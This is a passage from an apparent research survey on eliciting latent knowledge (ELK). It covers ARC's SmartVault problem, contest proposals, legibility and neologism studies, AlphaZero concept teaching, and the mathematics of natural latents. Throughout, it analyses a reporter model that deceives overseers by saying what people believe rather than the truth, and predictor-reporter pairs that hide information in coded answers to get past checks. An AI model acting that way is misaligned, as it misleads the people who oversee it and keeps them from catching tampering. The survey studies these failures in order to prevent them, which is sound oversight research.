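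Let *H* be the hypothesis that the person and the predictor are modelling the same reality and the reporter matches their parts correctly, and let *R* be the explanation that researchers find for its consistency. They would accept *H* when

P(*R* | *H*) / P(*R* | a random reporter) > 1 / P(*H*).

If only one candidate in a million is correct, *R* has to be more than a million times as likely for a correct reporter as for a random one. The ratio should stay low if the reporter turns out to contain a mechanism that searches for stories people would believe, because such a mechanism produces consistency whether or not the match is right.

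This approach most excited the authors in 2021, but they could not say precisely what counts as a "reason" for consistency. A precise definition would let them score each reporter together with the explanation of its consistency and train for a high score. Otherwise, the only available signal is whether people feel that the match is right, and training on that would reward any reporter that produced the feeling.

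The examples are also favourable cases for the idea. A five-cell pattern is easy to recognise because objects in the Game of Life are made of cells, and a simulation of our universe would likewise contain people and chairs made of smaller parts. The authors worried most about a mismatch with no such hierarchy, and they do not say what recognition would be like in that case.

### Making the predictor use human concepts

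Researchers could try to make the predictor depend on human concepts while it works, instead of translating a finished model. Many people proposed versions of this in a contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held in January and February 2022. The contest received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to ARC's *ELK prize results*.

Alex Turner's *ELK Proposal* (2022) places a simulation of the human labeller in the middle of the predictor. Suppose the predictor has 100 steps to forecast the footage. After 40 steps, an encoder writes the predictor's current understanding into the simulated person's variables. The simulated person reasons for 20 steps, a decoder converts the result back, and the predictor finishes in the last 40 steps. The encoder then writes the final state into the person's variables again, and a small reporter reads off the answer to a question. Training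 adjusts everything except the simulated person and rewards both accurate forecasts and correct answers.

The proposal relies on the simulated person being more useful when well informed. An encoder that only predicted what a person would believe after seeing the predicted footage would waste steps duplicating the person's work. The encoder might still translate honestly in the middle and switch to simulating a human at the end, where only the answer matters. Turner would make this harder by choosing the handover times at random, so that the encoder could not easily tell which kind of call it was serving.

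Evan Hubinger found a way around this. The encoder could show the simulated person accurate footage of what imaginary extra cameras would record, which would help the person reason about every training case. If an attack could also fool the imaginary cameras, the simulated person would believe the diamond was in place even though the predictor already represented it as being elsewhere. Turner accepted the counterexample and thought it 90% likely that every simple design has one.

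ARC also objected to this family of proposals because the predictor could describe a world in which a computer in the corner is running a calculation whose result is important. The simulated person would then spend the available time doing the calculation. That could be an excellent use of the person's reasoning, but the resulting beliefs would have almost nothing to do with the vault.

In Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's *ELK contest submission* (2022), the predictor has to ask the reporter questions in human language and base its forecast on the answers. A human simulator passes on less of what the system has inferred than a direct translator would, so the forecasts should be worse in difficult cases. However, the two components could learn a code in which even the choice between "the diamond is there" and "it's still there" carries a hidden message. Krakovna and colleagues suggest penalising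 long, unpredictable or unnatural answers, though this might reduce performance. The page for another entry, *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts*, describes hidden information of this kind as the proposal's biggest flaw.

Controlling the wording would not be enough, because the code could use the content of the answers. People can't check what happens on the dark side of the moon, so a reporter could choose its answers about the moon to carry information about the vault. Researchers could exclude questions about the moon, but ARC notes that when tampering is possible, people also can't tell from the footage whether it happened, and a reporter might use that answer in its code too. ARC still gave prizes to proposals that it could defeat only with such codes, because defeating them required it to assume that the codes can be efficient even when the answers must be consistent with one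 another.

Rewarding answers that help a *person* forecast the footage favours a reporter that says what fits people's expectations over one that tells the truth. Suppose the thief has covered the lens with a photograph in a way that people don't understand. Someone told truthfully that the diamond is gone will wrongly expect to see an empty pedestal, while someone told that it is safe will forecast the footage correctly. As ARC points out, the most useful answers for people who reason with their own model are those that describe the world as if it worked the way those people expect.

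Other entries proposed training a reporter on the judgments of a series of overseers, *H*(1) to *H*(*N*), each better informed than the one before, in the hope that it would extend the series to the truth. The reporter could instead learn to imitate some later overseer *H*(*M*), who would have caught everything in the training data but might miss the next attack. If the labels identify which overseer made each judgment, the reporter can't simply imitate *H*(*M*), because it has to reproduce every overseer's mistakes. But ARC argues that it would then probably learn a model of how the researchers produced the labels, and that this model could behave badly when asked about an overseer who could never have taken part.

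### Explanations that someone else can check

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes REMUL, a method for training a language model to write reasoning that several other models can follow. On four sets of reasoning problems, the trained model's reasoning received an average legibility score of 94.1. Training for correct answers alone lowered legibility by 2.1 points compared with the original model, so better answers do not automatically bring more readable reasoning. But another language model, GPT-OSS 20B, assigned the scores, and its ability to follow an argument is weak evidence that a person could.

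Reasoning may also be coherent from one line to the next but skip a critical step that only a strong model can supply, as *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns. In the SmartVault, a reporter might correctly describe every movement of the machinery but omit the effect in the transistors.

One way to catch omissions in an explanation is to have another system carry it out. In *TRUE* (2026), an explanation is a list of operations that reveals neither the intermediate values nor the final answer. An independent system that can't see the original problem must reach the correct result by following the list. A language model interprets the steps, and ordinary software does the arithmetic, to keep outside knowledge from making up for missing steps.

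This is a strict test of whether the steps are complete, but it does not show that the model used them. It also requires someone to know the correct answer. In the vault example, the steps might be "look for signs of tampering in the footage; if there are none, the diamond is safe". That procedure works whenever people can judge the footage, and the human simulator follows it.

Researchers can check labels for a model's own workings against the model itself, so the correct label doesn't depend on what a person believes about the world. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains one language model to describe what is happening inside another. If a direction in the second model's activations responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names", which researchers can test by running the second model on more text. But this test can't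 distinguish a direction that tracks whether the diamond is there from one that tracks whether people believe it is there, unless the researchers include a case in which the footage deceives people.

Some contest entries proposed training the reporter on such cases in a simulation, where researchers control both the diamond and the camera. ARC doubted that anyone could build a wide enough range of realistic simulations to train a predictor as good as one trained on the real world. If researchers also trained the predictor on real data, a reporter that translated honestly in the simulations might not do so outside them.

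## Can people be taught a model's concepts?

If a model uses a concept that nobody has, people might be able to learn it. They could then label cases they couldn't judge before, including an attack on the SmartVault that depends on the concept. Been Kim of Google DeepMind pictures the concepts people have and the concepts a machine has as two overlapping sets, *H* and *M*. The concepts in *M* − *H* are those that only the machine has.

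Both regions seem to have members in board games. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from its network. The usual candidate for *M* − *H* is the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that a general pattern lay behind the move, but nobody has yet identified it.

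Teaching can only help with *M* − *H*, the concepts the model has and people lack. If a predictor has no variable for diamonds, teaching people its other concepts won't provide one. People also have to connect the new concepts to their old ones, and imitative generalization can fail at this step.

### Training a model to use a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people need new words (neologisms) for machine concepts. They expect a machine's concept to differ from the human one even where a familiar word seems to fit. For example, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new word for what the neuron tracks would remind people that it may not match their own concept of sentiment.

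Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, but argue that the description could be too long to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form words like "houseboat". This claim is weaker than the paper's title, because people can understand a long description, though one that fills a book would still be a serious difficulty. Hewitt and colleagues also concede that having a word for a concept is not the same as understanding it.

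The proposed method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. All the other parameters stay fixed, so the model behaves as before whenever the word is absent. Each training example consists of a prompt *x* containing the word, a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻. Training looks for the embedding *E* that minimises the average of a loss

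L(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻),

which is low when the model makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the two kinds of response.

Hewitt and colleagues first used this method to give human concepts to Gemma, a Google language model. One word stood for keeping to a requested length, which the original model never did on their test questions. Another stood for variety. When repeatedly asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the original model nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target, compared with 69% for ten uniformly random guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

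Only one of their experiments conveyed a concept from the model to people. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a new word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. They then used the word in place of "good" in requests for "extremely good" and "extremely not good" answers. Gemma scored the resulting answers at an average of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, respectively. One answer to the first kind of request was an effusive tiramisu recipe, and one answer to the second was a refusal to give unsafe recipes. People learned something about which answers Gemma scores highly, but they could describe it in ordinary English.

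Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on a newer Gemma model. They trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and one-sentence answers, using 2,100 examples for each. They measured a word's success by how far it moved the model from its default behaviour towards the training examples:

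share of the gap closed = (score with the word − default score) / (score of the examples − default score).

The average was 92%. The researchers then asked the model what the words meant, although its training had included no definitions. The model described answers in the wrong-answer category as "like a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question".

A model can invent such descriptions, so Hewitt and colleagues tested them by replacing the new word in the prompt with each description and measuring the effect again. Long descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's answers to 12 questions, closed 83% of the gap on average. The best one-word synonyms closed 39%. Some synonyms, which the researchers call machine-only synonyms, worked for no reason that a person would recognise. For the one-sentence word, Gemma offered "lack", and asking for "a lack answer" reduced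 its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

This test shows whether a description works on a model, not whether it teaches a person the right concept. The long description of the wrong-answer word closed 127% of the gap, so it produced answers even more wrong than the training examples. But it told the model to reply with gibberish, such as a random word or a string of characters. Those replies are wrong answers, but a person who learned the concept from this description would not recognise a fluent, plausible error as an example of it.

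The paper also trained a word for something closer to a machine concept: answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. People can define this property with a formula but would struggle to recognise it by reading. Prompts containing the word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts containing five examples instead. People could therefore use the word to get these answers more reliably without being any better at recognising them.

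### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero's games

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people machine concepts directly, without naming them. They represented each concept as a direction in the activations of AlphaZero's network and taught it through chess positions in which the concept mattered. PNAS published a revised version of the paper in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

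They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, preferred different moves. These were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late in training. AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible continuations, so for each position the researchers could compare the continuation it chose with inferior ones it had considered. They recorded the network's activations at each step *t*, calling them **z**⁺ for the chosen line and **z**⁻ for an inferior line, and looked for a vector **v** that solved

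minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v** · **z**⁺(*t*) ≥ **v** · **z**⁻(*t*) at every step.

The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the other. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. The quantity ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero.

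Many of the resulting vectors stood for familiar ideas or fitted only one position. To find useful ones, the researchers tried teaching each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They used a version that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. This student trained on some positions that illustrated the concept and was then tested on others. It improved more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

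The next filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network, and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from *k* of the human directions **h**ᵢ and from *k* of the AlphaZero directions **a**ᵢ:

novelty = min ‖**v** − Σ *b*ᵢ**h**ᵢ‖² − min ‖**v** − Σ *c*ᵢ**a**ᵢ‖²,

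choosing the weights *b*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ to make each error as small as possible. They kept a concept only if the AlphaZero directions did better for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1% of what was left. Fewer than two in every hundred concepts passed both filters. The second is a rough test of what people know, since strong players may understand an idea that rarely appears in their games.

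Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same positions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters never saw a name or definition for any concept and had to learn from examples, much as the historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought students learn the terms of a theory.

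| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The PNAS version gives the last score as 7 out of 15, but both the gain of 6 percentage points printed beside it and the preprint's 44% fit 7 out of 16. Altogether, the grandmasters went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

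Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the published counts imply at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The scores are still evidence of an improvement, but weaker evidence than the reported standard error implies.

### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so in one line White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better. Without the advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before training and two of the four new ones afterwards.

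Players already know about queen sacrifices and know that provoking a weakness can be useful, but the way AlphaZero combined the two seemed new. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, which could also describe much of good chess. They admit that it may not be clear what the puzzles have in common for AlphaZero, so even they could not say exactly what the grandmaster was supposed to have learned.

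Finding the right move is also weak evidence that a player understands the idea behind it. In one of the preprint's examples, a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move before any training but missed a later queen move that was part of the plan. After training, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move in another puzzle on that concept. The scores can also be too low, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues attribute this to overthinking.

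The scores could also have risen because players learned a simpler lesson. After studying a dozen surprising solutions, a player might look harder for counterintuitive moves, or give less weight to captured pieces and more to space. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that such priming is possible, but think top players are less susceptible because they already search for unusual ideas. With the student network, they compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions. Researchers could run a similar comparison with people by giving some players equally surprising puzzles on unrelated concepts. They could also test positions where applying the concept and applying the simpler lesson lead to different moves, much as Vafa and colleagues tested Othello boards that differ but allow the same legal moves.

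The results also don't indicate how much of *M* − *H* people could learn. The grandmasters saw only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn, and the search covered only concepts that a single direction can represent. The discarded vectors included both familiar ideas and patterns that fitted only one position, so they are not evidence of alien concepts.

The study makes it plausible that experts, at least, can learn some unfamiliar machine concepts. For ELK, people would need to learn whichever concept a dangerous plan depended on, using a reasonable amount of resources compared with training the model by gradient descent. They would also need a way to check that they had learned it. AlphaZero's moves served as an answer key for the chess puzzles, but nobody has an answer key for an attack that only the predictor's concepts can describe.

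### Proofs without understanding

In mathematics, people may be able to check a machine's result before they understand it. A formal proof is written in a language exact enough for a computer program to verify every step mechanically, so people can rely on the check without understanding why the proof works.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) presents ten results that the company says solve or make substantial progress on long-standing open problems. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* (2026) lists subjects from quantum complexity to group theory and reports that independent review was still pending on 4 August. In a statement quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI says an internal version of its Astra model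 found the solutions. People then used the same model to prepare manuscripts, and the model did the formalization afterwards.

A verified formal proof establishes that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions given to the checker. People still have to judge whether those definitions express the question mathematicians were asking. The checker also doesn't verify the explanations in an accompanying manuscript, which could be misleading even if the theorem is true. Without a formal proof, experts have to check whether the argument is correct. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, that correctness was hard to establish without experts.

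Every object in a formal proof has a definition that leads back to notions mathematicians already accept, so nothing in the proof is untranslatable. But a reader could confirm each line without understanding why the objects were introduced or how to use them on another problem. Schut and colleagues define a concept as knowledge that a learner can apply to a new task, and by that standard the reader would not yet have learned one. Building on a proof is a better sign of understanding than checking it. OpenAI says mathematicians have already built on a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture that one of its models found in May.

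According to Willison (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao expects large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. In the August results, however, the model found the arguments and people helped write them up. If this becomes common, mathematicians may have to learn the creative idea after a computer has confirmed that it works.

The SmartVault's owners can't use a proof checker this way. They would first have to define "the diamond is in the vault" in terms of the predictor's variables, and they don't know how to make that translation.

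## Must a faithful translation exist?

In ELK, ARC assumes that some correct translation connects the predictor's description of the world to the human one and can answer straightforward physical questions. It also assumes that the predictor could find this translation fairly easily if training gave it a reason to. If the predictor discovered a new physics and described everything as strings in a four-dimensional space, those strings would still make up a universe with tables and apples in it. A system clever enough to work out the physics should be able to locate the apples, much as physicists can get from quantum mechanics to Newton's laws. ARC worries that training might reward the predictor for simulating a person instead of translating.

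A predictor with no translation is therefore not a counterexample to a proposed solution. If nothing in its state depends on whether the diamond is in the vault, it has no knowledge of this for a reporter to elicit. But people could use such a predictor to guard a diamond, so it matters when ARC's assumption is likely to hold.

Accurate prediction does not guarantee that a faithful translation exists between a model's world model and human concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can make exactly the same predictions and still have very different internal structures. Any guarantee has to come from further facts about the variables.

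### When one variable must be a function of another

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, identify those further facts. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains them with a latent variable *A*, and Bob with a latent variable *B*. If Alice is a person and Bob is the predictor, a translation exists when *A* is a function of *B*.

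The theorem starts from two assumptions. One is that Alice and Bob agree on the observations, so they give every pair of values for X₁ and X₂ the same probability. The other is mediation, which means that each latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. For Alice,

P(X₁, X₂ | *A*) = P(X₁ | *A*) P(X₂ | *A*),

and the same holds for Bob with *B* in place of *A*. For example, the way a die is loaded mediates between its rolls. Someone who already knows the loading learns nothing about later rolls from earlier ones.

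Alice's latent also needs a property called redundancy, which means that either observation is enough to work it out:

*A* = *f*₁(X₁) = *f*₂(X₂).

If X₁ and X₂ are two small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant, because either patch reveals it. A latent that has both properties is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Any reasonably large portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one portion gives almost no further information about the state of a distant portion.

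If *A* is natural, it is a function of *B*, whatever latent Bob uses. Given any value *b* of *B*, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so *f*₁(X₁) and *f*₂(X₂) are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal in Alice's model, and therefore in Bob's, because their models agree on the observations. If *f*₁(X₁) could still take more than one value given *b*, such as red or blue, learning its value would also reveal *f*₂(X₂), and the two would not be independent. So *A* has only one possible value for each value of *B*.

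This proof assumes that Alice's latent satisfies redundancy and Bob's satisfies mediation. Bob's latent does not have to be natural, and it may contain any amount of detail that Alice has never thought of. This suits ELK, where people know something about their own concepts but very little about the predictor's. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other kind of latent has this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent. It mediates, since someone who knows X₁ has nothing more to learn about it from X₂. He could equally use X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might choose, it must therefore be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is what redundancy requires. The converse holds only if Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise a constant would qualify, because a constant is a function of anything.

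### Carol's coin

Exact natural latents are rare, so the theorem has an approximate version that measures errors in bits. Let H(*A* | *B*) be the average uncertainty about *A* that remains for someone who knows *B*. It is zero if *B* settles the matter, and one bit if the rest is like a fair coin toss. If each observation leaves at most ε_red bits of *A* undetermined, and X₁ and X₂ still share ε_med bits of information given *B*, then

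H(*A* | *B*) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In the paper's worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_med is zero. The median is only approximately redundant because the two batches can have different medians when the coin is nearly fair.

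A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so only coins within 0.03 of fair leave much uncertainty about the other batch's median. These make up about 6% of the possible coins, and each leaves up to one bit of uncertainty. An exact calculation gives ε_red = 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that, given the bias, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median remain. Direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but still informative.

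Some pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if some feature appears in both observations and accounts for everything they share.

### A bit and its noisy copy

Suppose two sensors watch the diamond's pedestal. X₁ is a fair bit, the first sensor's report that the diamond is present (1) or absent (0). X₂ copies X₁ with a 10% chance of error. The joint probabilities are:

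| | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X₁ = 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Alice uses X₁ as her latent and Bob uses X₂. Both latents mediate, for the reason given above, and both agents assign exactly the probabilities in the table. No test of their predictions could tell them apart. Yet someone who knows Bob's latent can guess Alice's correctly only 90% of the time, which leaves

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

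undetermined. The same is true in the other direction.

The theorem does not apply because neither latent is redundant. No good replacement exists either. A constant is redundant, but it does not explain the 0.53 bits that the two reports share. Any other function of the reports has a total error of at least 0.47 bits.

A reporter that could read Bob's whole model might avoid this failure by looking up X₁, which the model also represents as an observation. But a third agent, Dana, believes that there is an actual diamond. In her model, the diamond is present half the time, and each sensor independently misreports it with a probability of about 5.3%. The chance that exactly one sensor is wrong is then 10%, so Dana makes the same predictions as Alice and Bob.

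Nothing in Bob's model determines whether Dana's diamond is present. When the sensors disagree, the diamond is equally likely to be present or absent, and even when they agree, both could be wrong. Someone who knows both reports still has, on average, about 0.13 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. The best any reporter for Bob could do is guess from the sensors, as a human simulator would. Training on forecasts gives Bob no reason to add a variable for the diamond, since his forecasts are already as good as Dana's. ARC's assumption excludes this case.

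A real diamond affects far more than two sensors. If a hundred independent sensors were split into two groups of fifty, either group would almost always be enough to tell whether the diamond was there. The diamond would then be very close to a natural latent over the two groups. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations this way because the error in their theorem grows with the number of separate observations. For example, they suggest treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500. So the case for a translation is strongest for facts that leave many independent traces, as long as the predictor and the person agree about those traces.

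### When the predictor knows more than people do

The predictor is useful because it forecasts better than people, so its forecasts will sometimes differ from theirs. The theorem can still apply, because it requires agreement only about X₁ and X₂. If people forecast ordinary footage as well as the predictor does, any human concept that is natural over ordinary footage has a translation. The theorem does not guarantee a translation for an attack that depends on transistor physics nobody understands, because people's forecasts would be wrong there.

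Two agents whose predictions are close may still have very different latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post, describes a channel with a million-bit input and a million-bit output. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. By a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, meaning that about 50 bits of evidence would persuade either agent of the other's view. But the whole million-bit message is approximately a natural latent for the first agent, while a constant is enough for the second, so their latents differ by a million bits.

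In the SmartVault, the channel could be the link between the room and the camera footage. A person who is nearly sure the link works treats the contents of the room as the common cause of everything on the screen, but a predictor that has detected tampering does not.

The post also offers a partial repair, which is to construct the natural latents differently. The two resulting latents still differ by about a million bits, but their values give nearly the same information about the channel, to within about 100 bits on average. An addition to the post showed that this construction always bounds the disagreement, though the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows. One reader questioned whether the original result was a defect, since a single decisive experiment can rightly make scientists abandon one set of concepts for another. That seems right about science, but it helps little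 in the vault, where the predictor may have seen evidence that people have not.

Redundancy causes a different difficulty. If a latent is natural over the footage people see, they can work it out from that footage and would need the predictor only to save effort. ELK is about facts that the footage does not reveal. Searching for plans with good-looking footage makes this worse, because it favours plans in which the loss of the diamond leaves no visible trace. "The diamond is in the vault" may therefore be close to natural in everyday operation but far from it when the footage does not show whether the diamond is there.

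The theorem could be more useful for observations that nobody has made yet. Suppose people and the predictor assign the same probabilities to the results of two independent inspections of the vault, either of which would settle whether the diamond was there. If the predictor's latent mediates between the inspections, it already determines their shared result, and people could in principle learn that result without inspecting anything. Someone would have to devise inspections that no attack could fool. People and the predictor would also have to agree closely enough to avoid the tiny-mixtures problem, which is hard once the predictor has evidence that people lack.

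Even where the theorem applies, it does not limit how long the translation can be. Bob's latent may be the raw footage, in which case the function from *B* to *A* must itself recognise a diamond in a video.

### Concepts that the data cannot pin down exactly

Most quantities people care about are harder to determine exactly than the colour of a bicycle. Carol's 1,000 flips give her a good estimate of the coin's bias but not its later digits, so the bias fails the redundancy condition. It does meet a looser condition, because once Carol has seen one batch of flips, she learns little more about the bias from the other. Researchers call a latent that mediates a stochastic natural latent if it meets this looser condition, and a deterministic natural latent if the observations nearly determine it.

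Rounding a latent may produce one that the observations nearly determine. In an example from a discussion of the *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025), a batch of observations gives a five-bit estimate of a latent, but the last bits are mostly noise. Keeping only the first bit loses little useful information, and the observations nearly determine that bit. The bounty was for showing whether something like this is always possible. If it is, the translation theorem covers many more concepts, though it translates only rounded versions of them.

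*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claimed a proof in August 2025. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, report that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours of working through it. In August 2026, David Lorell's *Redux* announced a new proof, which he had produced with the help of language models and checked in Lean, a language for formal proofs. For two observations, it shows that some deterministic latent always satisfies

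total deterministic error ≤ *C* × total stochastic error,

with *C* = 1771. Another researcher had formalised the conjecture independently, and Lorell's proof established that version too. Contributors have since reduced *C* to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true value is close to 2.

The size of *C* matters in practice. With *C* = 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits is guaranteed a deterministic counterpart with an error of at most 0.96 bits, which is almost as much as the one bit a yes-or-no variable can hold. If *C* were 2, the bound would be 0.02 bits. Like the formal proofs in mathematics described earlier, this one provides more certainty than understanding. Lorell chose not to write it out in prose, and he hopes a simpler proof will explain why the result is true.

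### Many concepts at once

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem compares a single latent of Alice's with whatever latents Bob has. But people's models contain many concepts at different scales, such as a tree and its branches. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation therefore compares whole collections of latents. Gillen and Chiang (2026) show in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* that agreement between natural latents is a special case of condensation's main result.

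In condensation, each latent belongs to the set of observations it helps to explain. A model's score on a group of observations measures how much the sum of the information in each latent that contributes to any of them exceeds the information in the observations themselves. A perfect model has no excess for any group.

Gillen and Chiang illustrate this with 36 points that fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A model could generate the points one at a time, each from all the earlier ones. It would do well on the sequence as a whole but badly on the last point alone, because every earlier step contributes to that point. A model with variables for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the shape of the clusters scores much better overall, though not perfectly, because one point does not fix the centre of its cluster exactly.

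If two models of the same observations are both perfect, their concepts correspond. A latent in one model, together with the more general latents above it, determines its counterpart in the other and can be recovered from it. But perfection is a strict condition, because each observation must be enough to reveal every latent that contributes to it.

Eisenstat examines weaker conditions in *Research directions in condensation* (2026). One of his examples is a random walk, in which a position moves up or down by one unit at each step. A model might summarise a long walk by its position at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on. Another model might cut the walk at slightly different places. Neither has a variable that exactly matches any of the other's, but translation is still possible because a few variables from one are enough to estimate each variable in the other.

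He also sees reasons to doubt that his stronger conditions hold for the colours at different points of a visual scene. In a picture of a tree, measurements of one branch also help locate the whole tree, so the latents for the branch and the tree are hard to separate unless their scales differ greatly. Camera footage is this kind of data, so the existing theorems may not cover it.

### Linear translations

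In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré approach translation through human feedback. They represent a person's ontology as a function λ that takes a course of events ξ and returns the strength of each human feature in it, such as how firmly a robot is gripping a ball. The value the person assigns to the events is a weighted sum of those strengths. But an evaluator usually sees only an observation *o*, such as a video, and judges it by the features that seem present, written ε(*o*).

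The difference between λ and ε matters because evaluators make mistakes. In a 2017 experiment, people watching a simulated robot hand sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball. Someone who knew what the evaluators believed could still learn from this feedback that they value grasping.

Nobody has a complete list of human features, so researchers would have to work with a substitute model that has its own features λ′ and its own account of evaluators' beliefs ε′. Lang and Forré prove that the substitute can represent everything it needs to about the person's values and feedback when there is a linear map *T* with

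λ(ξ) = *T* λ′(ξ) and ε(*o*) = *T* ε′(*o*).

Researchers don't have to know *T*, as long as it exists. The two equations separate truth from belief. If a thief takes the diamond and covers the camera lens with a photograph of it, *T* must translate the model's account of events into "the diamond is gone" and its account of the evaluator's beliefs into "the diamond is there".

This gives a precise condition for translation, but no proof that trained models meet it. Lang and Forré take some encouragement from sparse autoencoders, which also rely on linear maps. That evidence is suggestive at best, since a weighted sum can't capture a concept like "in a robber's pack". Bob's model of the two sensors fails more completely, because no function of its variables, linear or otherwise, gives the position of Dana's diamond.

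### Learning what causes what

A system that has to cope with change may need to represent the world more accurately than one that only forecasts familiar data. For example, a guard who has noticed that the alarm rings when the diamond is missing can do well for years without knowing why it rings. But if someone cuts the alarm's wire, only a guard who understands how the alarm works will know to stop relying on it.

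*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general version of this. An agent's regret is how far its decisions fall short of the best available. If an agent keeps its regret low across a large enough set of changes to the process that generates its data, such as changes to the distribution of a variable, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that process. If the agent has no regret, the model is exact. Richens and Everitt also recovered a causal model of some synthetic data by observing only how an agent's decisions varied across such changes.

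This makes it less likely that a highly adaptable agent relies only on surface correlations. It does not show that the agent uses human concepts, because the theorem takes the set of variables as given. If researchers describe the vault in terms of wires, alarms and diamonds, they can use the agent's decisions to work out how those variables affect one another, and if they describe it in terms of particles, they can work out causal relations among particles in the same way. In both cases researchers infer the model from the agent's behaviour, and the agent's internal variables could differ from both sets.

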